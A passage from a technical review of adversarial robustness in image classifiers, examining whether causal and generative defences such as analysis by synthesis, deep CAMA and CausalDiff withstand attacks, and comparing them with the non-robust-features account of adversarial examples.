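4. If no candidate matches, leave the image unclassified.

They conclude that this procedure "cannot be fooled", since rendering a teapot never produces a picture of a cat.

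The conclusion follows, but only under strong assumptions: the causal model must be correct, the list of possible causes complete, and the search exhaustive. An exhaustive search is infeasible at any realistic scale, because even a cause described by 20 numbers with 100 possible values each gives $10^{40}$ candidates. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using an ordinary network to guide the search, but the guarantee no longer holds if the guided search stops early.

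The argument also needs every image to have only one possible label. In their proof, Kilbertus and colleagues use the fact that each cause has a single label and produces a single image. This doesn't guarantee one label per image, because two causes with different labels might produce the same image, as with the ambiguous stroke. They rule this out in a footnote by assuming that the inverse problem has a unique solution.

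Uniqueness is hard to reconcile with small perturbations. If the search accepts only exact matches, changing one pixel by one level will usually produce an image that no candidate reproduces, and the procedure will decline to classify it. Kilbertus and colleagues consider refusal the correct response to a heavily manipulated image, but it would count as a failure in a measure of robust accuracy. Adding camera noise to the list of causes would let the altered image match again, but with enough noise almost any object could have produced almost any image, so the match would no longer be unique.

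A practical version has to look for the closest match. Suppose that a clean image matches its own cause exactly and lies at least a distance $d$ from every image that another class can produce. After a perturbation of size $\epsilon$, the right cause is at most $\epsilon$ away and every cause from another class is at least $d - \epsilon$ away, so the predicted class stays correct as long as $\epsilon < d/2$. This guarantee comes from the distance between the classes, and a classifier that compares an image with stored examples gets a similar guarantee without a causal model.

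As evidence, Kilbertus and colleagues cite four defences that synthesise images until one matches the input. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) lists three of them among defences that later attacks showed to be ineffective. Those three pass the synthesised image, instead of the input, to an ordinary classifier that is as vulnerable as before, so their failure doesn't count against a search that reads the label directly from the cause.

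### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott and colleagues built something much closer to that search, under the name *analysis by synthesis* (ABS). For each of the ten digits they trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers $z$ and the other generates an image from $z$. When classifying, they discard the compressing network, because an attacker could fool it, and search for the best $z$ instead. Up to a constant, the score of class $c$ is

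$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \Big[ -R(z) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \| G_c(z) - x \|_2^2 \Big]$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the class's network generates, $R(z)$ is a penalty for unusual values of $z$, and $\sigma$ is a constant. The search tries 8,000 random points and takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. The class with the highest score wins, after some rescaling. A second version, Binary ABS, also turns every pixel fully black or white before classifying.

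The table shows accuracy on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An image counts as correct under attack only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack of that type. The attacks included one designed specifically against ABS.

| Classifier | No attack | Euclidean length up to 1.5 | Every pixel by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
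| Ordinary network, black-or-white pixels | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% | 22% | 34% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

ABS does far better than adversarial training when the perturbation is limited in Euclidean length or in the number of pixels it changes. The smallest perturbations that fool ABS tend to produce digits that people would find ambiguous, which suggests that it relies on the strokes people look at.

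Two rows suggest that other things contribute, though. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. It has no generative model, yet it beats adversarial training under the Euclidean limit, as one would expect if distance between the classes provides part of the protection. And with the limit on every pixel, plain ABS collapses to 8%. Binary ABS reaches 77%, but an ordinary network given the same black-or-white pixels reaches 64%, so most of that robustness comes from a trick that works because MNIST digits are almost black and white to begin with. (The 0.3 limit favours the adversarially trained network, which trained at exactly that limit. Schott and colleagues note that at 0.35 Binary ABS would be well ahead.)

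They also acknowledge that nobody can compute exact gradients through the search, which may have weakened the attacks. The method did poorly on photographs, with only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a preliminary experiment without any attack.

### Generative classifiers with different graphs

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) compared seven classifiers that assume different causal graphs between the image $x$, the label $y$ and a hidden variable $z$. Three are discriminative, meaning they model the label given the image, and four are generative. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 tests included only aeroplanes and frogs because two of the generative classifiers scored below 50% on the full ten classes.

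The generative classifiers were generally more robust. If the reason were that they model the true mechanism, one would expect the graphs in which the label causes the image to do best. The results under white-box PGD don't bear this out:

| Assumed graph | MNIST, limit 0.3 | Aeroplanes and frogs, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $y \to z \to x$ | 7.4% | 67.9% |
| $y \to z$, and both cause $x$ | 2.3% | 67.3% |
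| $z \to y$, and both cause $x$ | 4.0% | 67.7% |
| $x \leftarrow z \to y$ | 29.7% | 83.9% |

The model that clearly performed best has a hidden common cause of image and label, and no arrow between them. Reversing the arrow between $y$ and $z$ makes almost no difference when both cause the image. On MNIST, a variant of PGD with momentum cut the best model's accuracy to about 5%, in the same range as the other three. Li and colleagues found that forcing all the information through a small $z$ helped against attacks with this kind of limit, which may explain part of the result without reference to causes.

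On the full CIFAR-10, the generative classifiers took features from an ordinary pretrained network as input instead of pixels. They were more robust than that network and kept clean accuracy around 90%, but they modeled the network's features rather than how the world produces images.

To check that their defence did not simply hide its gradients, Li and colleagues ran attacks that don't use gradients, and these were less effective than PGD. The test was sensible but not sufficient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke their classifiers and twelve other published defences, using an attack designed for each one. The attack on Li and colleagues' classifiers concentrated on the most important component of the defence and used a different objective. The 2020 paper adds that the underlying techniques may still have merit, but a strong adaptive evaluation would be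 needed to demonstrate it.

### When the generative model is only nearly right

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) provides the most informative evidence against the search argument. Its classifier uses a flow model, a reversible network that gives the exact likelihood of an image under each class. The classifier picks the most likely class and rejects the image as suspicious if its likelihood is too low. The best version correctly classified 99.3% of MNIST digits and 84.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

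They attacked it with the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from an image of the wrong class and moves towards the original while the classifier still gives the wrong answer. In the adapted version, the image must also stay likely enough to avoid rejection. The attack never succeeded on MNIST but succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, with a Euclidean limit of only 33/255. An adapted gradient-based attack had got past both the classifier and the detector on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence look excellent.

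To find out why the datasets differ, Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of images from different classes. For digits, only 0.5% of the pairs stayed above the model's rejection threshold all the way from one image to the other. For CIFAR-10, every pair did, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject about a fifth of real test photographs. On average, the model assigned the CIFAR-10 blends a slightly higher likelihood than real photographs.

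Fetaya and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits in describing it, while the rest of a photograph takes thousands. Training a model to maximise likelihood therefore does little to keep the classes apart. They tested this by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends again looked as plausible as real images. They did not repeat the attack on this dataset.

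They also proved that a generative classifier can be almost perfect and still be easy to attack. In their construction, class 0 lies mostly in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius $1+\Delta$, with a small fraction of its points inside the unit ball. Class 1 lies mostly between radius 2 and radius 3, with a far smaller fraction inside the unit ball. The model describes class 1 perfectly but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius $1+\Delta$. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface. With 100 dimensions and $\Delta = 0.1$, the unit ball contains only 0.007% of the larger ball's volume. The model therefore gives class 0 almost no probability inside the unit ball and assigns points there to class 1. An attacker can change the predicted class of a typical class 0 point by moving it inwards by at most $\Delta$. The move also raises the point's likelihood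 under the model, so the detector does not flag it.

With enough dimensions, the KL divergence between the model and the true distribution can be arbitrarily small in both directions while about half of all inputs remain vulnerable to this attack. Kilbertus and colleagues' guarantee assumes a correct causal model, but learned models are at best nearly correct. This result means that the guarantee doesn't extend to models that are nearly correct on average.

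A smooth mechanism isn't purely an advantage either. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) shows that if a smooth generative model approximates the images, no classifier can exceed a certain level of robustness, whether it uses a perfect search or an ordinary network. Existing classifiers are still below that limit, so it doesn't explain their present weakness.

Better generative models might avoid some of these failures. Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step, produce much more convincing photographs than the autoencoders and flow models of 2018. A diffusion model trained on labelled images can classify a new image by removing added noise from it under each possible label. The chosen label is the one with which the model removes the noise best. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) proposes a defence based on a diffusion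 model. Testing defences of this type requires particularly careful attacks, because classification involves random noise and many passes through the network, both of which make gradients less reliable. More generally, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) judges that adversarial training still holds up in practice despite its drawbacks, but that no defence yet combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

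### Task direction and generative modelling

Schölkopf's hypothesis is that predicting effects from causes should be safer than predicting causes from effects. The experiments test whether a generative method helps on a fixed task, so they don't compare the two directions. Schölkopf cites analysis by synthesis (ABS) as support, but ABS still infers a digit from its image, which is anticausal by his own description. Its success on MNIST is equally consistent with the view that direction is irrelevant and that modelling the input is simply good practice.

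None of these experiments varied the direction of the task alone. Li and colleagues varied the graph inside the model, while the task stayed the same. Fetaya and colleagues changed the dataset, and the attack's success rate went from 0% to 100% although the classifier inferred a label from an image both times. If both tasks are anticausal, as the hypothesis assumes, something other than direction can make all the difference. (Whether the label of a photograph causes the photograph at all is a separate dispute.)

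The only evidence about causal tasks is a lack of reported adversarial examples. In 2018 Kilbertus and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, researchers had demonstrated adversarial examples only in the anticausal direction. They argued that the one apparent exception, an attack on a variational autoencoder, actually targeted the encoder, which infers causes from effects. But researchers at the time mostly attacked image classifiers, so they may have found no examples in causal tasks only because they had rarely looked for them.

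A fair comparison of causal and anticausal prediction would have to control for the number of inputs. An attacker can change thousands of entries in an image, whereas many causal tasks have only a few inputs and would be harder to attack whatever the direction of prediction. Simulated data could provide this control. An experimenter could generate pairs of vectors $a$ and $b$ with 1,000 entries each, where a known mechanism produces $b$ from $a$ with some noise, and use similar rules to give each vector a binary label. One network would predict the label of $b$ from $a$, which is causal, and an identical network would predict the label of $a$ from $b$, which is anticausal. The experimenter would adjust the noise until both networks were equally accurate on clean data, then attack both with the same limit on perturbation size.

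The causal task needs two scores, one against the original label and one against the label that the simulator produces from the perturbed $a$. If the causal network does better only on the second score, its advantage is that the correct label changed with the input. If it does better on both, causal mechanisms are easier to learn robustly. Repeating the experiment with generative classifiers in both directions would then show whether modelling the input helps in either direction or only when the input is an effect.

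## Modelling the attacker's manipulation as a separate cause

A generative classifier whose graph contains no attacker has to treat an attacked image as an unusual natural one. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) therefore adds the manipulation to the graph as a separate cause and introduces deep CAMA ("causal manipulation augmented model"), a classifier designed to infer it. CausalDiff, a 2024 defence by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, has no such variable and groups the perturbation with the other causes of the image that don't affect the label. The paper reports 83.01% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly eight points above the RobustBench record, but there are good reasons to doubt that figure.

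### What counts as a valid attack

In deep CAMA's graph, the image $X$ has three causes:

- $Y$, the label, such as the digit someone wrote.
- $Z$, the causes that nobody can manipulate in the application at hand, such as the writer's handwriting.
- $M$, the causes that an attacker can manipulate, such as the digit's position or rotation.

A valid attack is an intervention on $M$ that leaves $Y$ and $Z$ unchanged. Changing $Y$ would change the right answer, and by definition the attacker cannot change $Z$. Most of what other accounts call style is therefore split between $Z$ and $M$.

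This definition doesn't limit how much pixel values can change, so moving a digit several pixels to the left is valid even though it changes many of them by nearly their full range. The reason to model $M$ is that intervening on it doesn't change the mechanism that produces the image from its three causes. A classifier that has learned this mechanism could infer the attacker's manipulation and correct for it.

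### How deep CAMA trains and classifies

The model is a variational autoencoder built around the product

$$p(x,y,z,m) = p(m)\,p(z)\,p(y)\,p(x \mid y,z,m)$$

which treats the label and the manipulation as independent. They may be dependent in the training data, but Zhang, Zhang and Li argue that an intervention on $M$ cuts any arrow from $Y$ to $M$. Training and classification then go as follows:

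1. Train on clean images with $do(m=0)$, where 0 stands for "no manipulation". If some training images are manipulated, the model infers their $m$.
2. Given a test image, let one network propose a value of $m$.
3. For each class $y_c$, let another network propose $K$ values of $z$, and score how well the class explains the image:

$$\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x \mid y_c, z_c^k, m)\,p(y_c)\,p(z_c^k)}{q(z_c^k \mid x, y_c, m)}$$

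4. Convert the scores into class probabilities, which is Bayes' rule. The denominator $q$ corrects for how likely the network was to propose each $z$.

An optional step, test-time fine-tuning, adapts the model to manipulations that were absent from its training data. It adjusts the model to make unlabelled test images more probable, but updates only the networks that process $M$, so what the model has learned about digits and handwriting stays fixed.

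For example, suppose that class 0 produces numbers near 0, class 1 produces numbers near 10, and someone adds 6 to every test input. A classifier with its threshold at 5 now assigns everything to class 1. But the unlabelled inputs form clusters near 6 and 16, and only a common shift of 6 explains both. Once the model has learned that shift, it classifies both clusters correctly.

Fine-tuning matters a great deal because the model learns nothing about manipulations from clean training. The clean objective uses only $m=0$ and doesn't include the network that proposes $m$.

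### Shifted and attacked images

The main experiments used MNIST digits shifted vertically or horizontally. An ordinary network trained on one kind of shift got better at that kind and worse at the other. A larger network did no better. With a convolutional network, whose design should help with shifts, training on vertical shifts still hurt accuracy on horizontal ones, though the reverse had little effect.

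Deep CAMA trained on clean digits was only slightly better than the ordinary network before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on images with the same shift clearly helped, and 1% of the test set was enough. Fine-tuning on the other shift did no harm, but it didn't help with horizontal test shifts. The authors say they don't claim superior robustness to unseen manipulations without fine-tuning.

When the training set included shifted digits, the model learned to separate position from the image's other features. When it regenerated a shifted digit with $do(m=0)$, it produced the same digit in the centre of the image. This is the best evidence in the paper that $M$ can come to represent a real manipulation.

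Zhang, Zhang and Li also attacked the clean-trained model with FGSM and PGD. It was much more robust than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points without lowering clean accuracy. However, the model was fine-tuned on all the attacked test images, and the paper measures the gain by comparing accuracy on the adversarial examples before and after fine-tuning. If the attacker computed the perturbations against the original model, part of the gain may arise just because the model has since changed. An attacker who expects the fine-tuning would optimise the whole batch of images against it.

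Deep CAMA classified less than half of the clean images correctly on the full CIFAR-10, so the experiment used only the aeroplanes and frogs. On these two classes, its clean accuracy was 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network. Deep CAMA was again more robust, but fine-tuning added only 5 to 8 points, and PGD with a limit of 0.2 defeated the fine-tuned model too. Its training included images with random noise, and training on such images can improve robustness by itself. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues later ran deep CAMA on all ten classes, they measured an accuracy of 32.19% on clean images and 3.38% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

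### Measurement data and a wrong graph

A second version of deep CAMA handles data in which each variable has a known role. Suppose a doctor infers an illness $Y$ from a patient's age $A$, which affects the risk of illness, a pain score $X$, which the illness affects, and a dose of painkiller $C$, which also affects the pain score. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid a,x,c) = \frac{p(y \mid a)\,p(x \mid y,c)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid a)\,p(x \mid y',c)}$$

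The distribution of doses, $p(c)$, no longer appears in the expression, so the right inference from a given age, pain score and dose stays the same even if every patient starts taking more painkillers.

Zhang, Zhang and Li tested this on simulated data with 450 training examples, five classes and 20 input numbers. When they shifted the variables that correspond to the painkiller, the ordinary network's accuracy dropped drastically, while deep CAMA's barely changed. Deep CAMA also did better under adversarial attacks that could change only $X$ and $C$.

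They present this as an advantage of using the causal mechanism. But the formula holds for any classifier that estimates $p(y \mid a,x,c)$ accurately, including an ordinary network that receives all three inputs. The difference must come from how the two models learn from few examples and extrapolate beyond them. The right graph can still help a lot with both, since it specifies which relationships to learn separately.

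Deep CAMA loses some of its benefit when the causal graph is wrong. When some effects of $Y$ were mislabelled as painkiller-type variables, it lost accuracy but remained more accurate than the ordinary network if the errors were few. In a harsher test that swapped pairs of variables between the two roles, one swap did little damage, but several made the model much less robust.

### Why gradient-based attacks don't fit the model

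The paper treats FGSM and PGD inconsistently. It first describes adversarial perturbations as a special kind of intervention on $M$. In the experiments, it says that FGSM and PGD may not be valid, because they depend on the label and could change the true class. The conclusion says that the design excludes gradient-based attacks, which depend on both the label and the network under attack, and leaves them to future work.

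The problem is the step that made $M$ and $Y$ independent, because only a hard intervention cuts the arrows into $M$. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker computes the perturbation from the label, so the attack is a soft intervention, as in CausalAdv's graph.

In the example with two clusters, an attacker who knows the labels can add 6 to each input from class 0 and subtract 6 from each input from class 1. This moves the clusters to about 6 and 4, which no common shift can explain. The smallest manipulations that would explain them are $-4$ for the inputs near 6 and $+4$ for those near 4, which puts every input in the wrong class. Deep CAMA can undo a shift of 6 that doesn't depend on the label, but its graph does not model a shift of the same size that does.

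Its direct successor, *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024), ignores this restriction. It defines $M$ as the adversarial perturbation itself and acknowledges that white-box attacks compute $M$ from the label, but keeps the independent product. Its generative classifier takes both the image and features from a pretrained network. This solves the problem of clean accuracy, which rises to 92.48% on CIFAR-10 and 70.11% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 model also keeps more than 80% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.05.

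That limit is a Euclidean length, and at face value it is a tenth of the 0.5 used in CausalDiff's tests. Zhao and colleagues tested only with FGSM and PGD. They train only on clean images with $m=0$, yet sample $m$ from the inference network when classifying. Going by their description of the training loss, that network is never trained, so $m$ is close to random noise. If so, the robustness can't come from knowledge of manipulations, and testing a version without $M$ would show whether the variable has any effect. *An Anomaly Detection System Based on Generative Classifiers for Controller Area Network* (2024) applies the same graph to intrusion detection in vehicles, where $M$ stands for unseen attacks, although its training data contain no attacks.

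### How CausalDiff separates the causes of an image

CausalDiff has the same graph shape as CausalAdv, with content $C$ and style $S$. (The paper calls them $S$ and $Z$.) An encoder turns an image into two vectors, $c$ and $s$, and a diffusion model learns to regenerate the image from them. At each layer of the diffusion network, $s$ multiplies the internal features and $c$ is added to them:

$$h_{\text{out}} = s_{\text{scale}} \cdot h + c_{\text{bias}}$$

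Zhang, Chen and colleagues reason that an added vector can change the meaning of the features, while a multiplier works more like a style control. Training maximises

$$I(X;C,S) + I(Y;C) - I(C;S) - \lambda I(X;C,S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The two vectors together should describe the image, $c$ should predict the label, and neither should reveal the other. The last term limits how much detail they keep. Only the label term tells the two vectors apart, because the classifier sees $c$ and never $s$. (Whether such a loss can recover the true causes is a separate question.)

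Classifying an attacked image takes three stages:

1. **Purification.** Five gradient steps make the image more probable under the diffusion model, which should remove the perturbation.
2. **Causal factor inference.** Starting from the encoder's output, ten more steps look for the $c$ and $s$ that best regenerate the purified image.
3. **Classification.** A small classifier predicts the label from $c$ alone.

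The second stage is analysis by synthesis with a much better image generator, but it is slow. On one type of graphics card, CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds per image, compared with 0.011 seconds for an ordinary network.

### CausalDiff's results

The table shows CausalDiff's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without some of its stages. StAdv is an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing each pixel's value.

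| Version | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 per pixel | AutoAttack, Euclidean 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
| Purification, then an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |
| Causal factor inference, no purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |
| Encoder's $c$, no purification or search | 91.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | not reported |

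Under the per-pixel limit, CausalDiff also had the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 (56.25%, compared with 53.12% for the next best method) and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs (80.86%, compared with 74.78%). Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 65.62%. The tests used 512 randomly chosen images, so sampling error alone is about three or four points either way.

In the last row of the table, the attack succeeds on every image, even though the encoder has learned to separate $c$ from $s$ and the classifier uses only $c$. Separating the factors on clean images evidently doesn't keep an adversarial perturbation out of $c$. This is unsurprising, because CausalDiff isn't trained on attacked images and nothing in its loss steers perturbations into $s$. Its robustness must therefore come from the search and the purification.

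Separating content from style seems to improve robustness. Removing the $-I(C;S)$ term lowered robust accuracy from 69.14% to 65.04% in the version without purification. In the experiment on artificial data described earlier, a model with one undivided hidden vector kept 61.4% accuracy under the strongest attack, about ten points less than the model with two. The ordinary classifier fell to 0%, so most of the gain came from modelling how the inputs arise rather than from splitting content and style.

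The comparison with earlier causal defences is less reliable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured 8.76% accuracy under AutoAttack for CausalAdv-T, while its own paper reported 54.09%. They used a different architecture, but that is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked the whole CausalDiff defence, computing gradients through purification, inference and classification together. This is a more complete test than many defences of this kind have faced, but several of their own results still suggest that the attacks were too weak.

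StAdv lowered the accuracy of four standard adversarially trained networks to between 2.9% and 5.3%, while the three causal ones kept between 48.6% and 82.5%. It had no net effect on CausalDiff without purification, whose accuracy was 91.21% before and after the attack. With the full defence, accuracy differed by two images out of 512. The effect on CausalDiff was so small that the attack may well have failed to find a useful direction.

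The gain from the search is also suspicious. Robust accuracy rises from 0% to 69.14%, even though the search takes only ten steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and so ends close to the encoder's output unless the gradients are very large. Perhaps a tiny correction is enough, or perhaps the search mainly makes the gradients harder for an attack to follow. Testing the version with the search on the adversarial examples that fooled the encoder would help distinguish these explanations. If most of the examples still work, 69.14% is an overestimate.

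Purification and inference also use random noise, and the four standard attacks in AutoAttack don't average over it. The CausalDiff paper reports results for one attack that does, BPDA+EOT, which averages over 20 draws but replaces the defence's true gradient with an approximation. CausalDiff scored 88.48% under this attack. But DiffPure, an earlier purification defence, scored 81.40% under the same attack and only 53.12% under AutoAttack, so the 88.48% is weak evidence that CausalDiff is robust.

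Other work on diffusion-based purification gives more reason for caution. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, warned that researchers often test these defences with attacks designed for adversarially trained networks. *ADBM* (2024) judged earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and used full gradients, many noise draws and more attack steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws in advance and concluded that such defences rely on randomness to evade attacks and don't really remove the perturbation.

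Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that even gradients averaged over the noise can mislead the attacker. They also point out that testing each image once doesn't account for an attacker who submits it repeatedly. If a randomised defence classifies an attacked image correctly 95% of the time, and the attacker submits it ten times independently, the defence classifies all ten correctly only about 60% of the time.

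The DiffBreak attack makes smooth, low-frequency changes that diffusion models find hard to remove. In *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of two standard purification defences to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, although the paper's own purification method did much better. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks to a person instead of how much each pixel changes, so these scores aren't comparable with results at a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

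CausalDiff's 83.01% may therefore be far too high. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the models that compete on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training. That paper uses diffusion models only during training, so classifying an image takes no extra computation.

### Later work on separating and manipulating causes

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used similar models for other purposes and tested their robustness with methods much milder than AutoAttack. *Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) separates the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and reports better accuracy under FGSM than two rival methods. *CausalCLIP* (2025) separates causal from non-causal features to detect AI-generated images, and tests robustness to blur and JPEG compression.

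*Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) uses FGSM perturbations as artificial non-causal factors when training object detectors. It argues that the perturbations have no causal link to the category and that people can't see them. But FGSM computes the perturbation from the label, and the deep CAMA paper excludes such attacks because of that dependence.

*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) proves a robustness guarantee for nonlinear models under shifts of limited strength and tests it on simulated and single-cell data. The guarantee covers changes to the whole data distribution, which is a different problem from an attacker picking a separate perturbation for each image.

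*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a causal image generator to test classifiers instead of defending them. The generator changes a chosen nuisance variable and produces the image that would have resulted, much as deep CAMA redraws a shifted digit in the centre. This requires a named nuisance variable with at least some labels, which adversarial perturbations lack.

The separation also needs a stricter check than CausalDiff received. Zhang, Chen and colleagues plotted the style vectors in two dimensions and saw no grouping by class, but such a plot can hide class information that a classifier would find. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) audited a different factorised model and found that its style variable contained a lot of class information. Shrinking the style variable reduced this leakage the most, by 7.4 points on one dataset and 42.9 on another,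 though part of the drop may only reflect a weaker representation.

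## The case that correlations are enough

Defences built on causal graphs rely on unmeasured variables, such as content, style or a hidden confounder. Ilyas and colleagues start from only the distribution of labelled images and the set of perturbations an attacker may use. If these are enough to explain adversarial examples, a causal graph is unnecessary.

### Vulnerability from the data and a perturbation limit

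Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, and that an image consists of two measurements that vary independently within each class. The first averages $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.05$ for cats and $-0.05$ for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is a copy of the first at a twentieth of the scale, so the two predict the label equally well. The best classifier adds the first measurement to 20 times the second. Now let an attacker change each measurement by up to 0.1:

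| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement only | 84% | 82% |
| Second measurement only | 84% | 16% |
| Best combination of both | 92% | 47% |

Ordinary training favours the best combination of measurements, and the attack makes that combination fail. We could work this out without knowing why the second measurement differs between cats and dogs.

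Ilyas and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for two classes with normal distributions. The variation in the data defines a measure of distance, in which the size of a change is judged relative to the usual variation in that direction. A classifier is vulnerable to the extent that this measure differs from the one used to limit the attacker. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions. Robust training blends the two measures of distance, which has the same effect as assuming the fragile measurement is noisier than it is.

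The definitions also account for the relabelling experiment and for transfer, in which a perturbation computed for one network fools another. Both follow if perturbations carry predictive features that separately trained networks share.

If this is right, adversarial examples without useful features should not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them should learn nothing from them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built examples with both properties. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, report that his dataset fits the trend in their plot of how much networks learn from perturbed images against how often the attacks transfer. One extra point is modest evidence, but it comes from a critic who was trying to build a counterexample.

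The definitions are also easy to apply to other datasets, since they require only labelled images and a perturbation limit. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies them to medical images.

### Causal graphs without tests

Papers that give causal accounts usually take their causal graph from background knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues did for CausalAdv and Hua and colleagues did for CausalIB. Tang and colleagues "postulate" that non-robust features are confounding effects.

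These graphs also contradict each other. In CausalAdv's graph, style is independent of content, while in Hua and colleagues' graph, style is a common cause of the image and the label. Both groups report that their defence improved robust accuracy. At most one of the two graphs is right, so such an improvement can't be good evidence for the graph a defence is based on.

Image and label data alone may not show why a feature correlates with the label. In the cat and dog example, the second measurement might reflect fur texture, which is an effect of the animal. Or it might reflect a slight tint that differs between cameras, if one studio photographed all the cats and another all the dogs. The studio would then be a common cause of the animal and the tint. Both explanations can produce exactly the same distribution of images and labels, and so the same classifier and the same accuracy under attack.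 Someone who only wants to explain the attack has no reason to choose between them.

### Whether the definition is circular

The definition of a non-robust feature depends on the attacker, which is why Tang and colleagues call the reasoning circular. But it depends on the attacker only through the set of permitted perturbations, and it doesn't refer to any attack algorithm or network.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) makes the dependence explicit by writing the limit $\epsilon$ into the formula for robust usefulness. The same feature can then be robust at one limit and non-robust at another. With a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the second measurement would still average $+0.04$ for cats under attack and so count as robust. The definition is not circular just because robustness is relative to a threat, as a watch's waterproofing is relative to a stated depth.

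The relabelling experiment tests whether photographs contain such features, which the definition leaves open. Engstrom and colleagues explain its role with two possible worlds. In one, adversarial examples are merely bugs, because the network is sensitive to directions that don't help to classify new images. In the other, those directions do help. Attacks succeed in both worlds, but training on relabelled images produces an accurate classifier only in the second, as it did in the experiment.

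They don't claim that every adversarial example belongs to the second world. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the others "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate category. This makes the account more accurate but harder to refute, because a perturbation that doesn't fit can be called a bug. The distinction is useful only with a test, such as Nakkiran's, that shows which category an example belongs to.

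### What the definitions leave out

As Tang and colleagues point out, we can't tell from a correlation which features will still predict the label when the distribution changes. If the two studios swap cameras, the tint points to the wrong animal, and the best combination drops from 92% accuracy to 50% without any attack. If the second measurement reflects fur texture instead, the swap changes nothing. Both versions of the feature were equally useful and robust before the swap, so we would have needed to know the causes to decide which one to trust.

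This gap matters less for norm-bounded attacks than for other changes. Robust usefulness already accounts for the worst permitted perturbation, and a causal graph would not change its value. The graph would help in deciding which other changes to prepare for. Engstrom and colleagues agree that bounded pixel changes are a very small part of what a network should withstand. One could add camera swaps to the permitted set, but only after thinking of them.

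A related gap exists even when the distribution stays the same, because a feature's usefulness is an average. In the example, the second measurement points to the wrong animal in 16% of unattacked images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features mislead standard networks on clean photographs in this way, a question most work on these features does not address.

Tang and colleagues also ask why people ignore features that are so useful to networks. They see no reason for human vision to extract fewer features than an artificial network, since it has more neurons and more kinds of them. Their causal explanation is the retinal sampling that CiiV imitates.

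Ilyas and colleagues mostly take human perception as given. They describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, in which predictive features are fragile under a "human-selected notion of similarity". They don't explain the mismatch between people and networks.

The causal explanation isn't the only one. Suppose an eye adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both measurements. The second measurement is now almost useless, and its best weight falls from 20 times the first's weight to about a quarter of it. The attack then removes about 12% of the average score instead of more than 100%. A learner with this eye would ignore the fragile feature without knowing anything about its causes. A larger brain could not recover the signal this eye loses, but whether human vision works this way is an empirical question.

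### Features that other learning methods barely use

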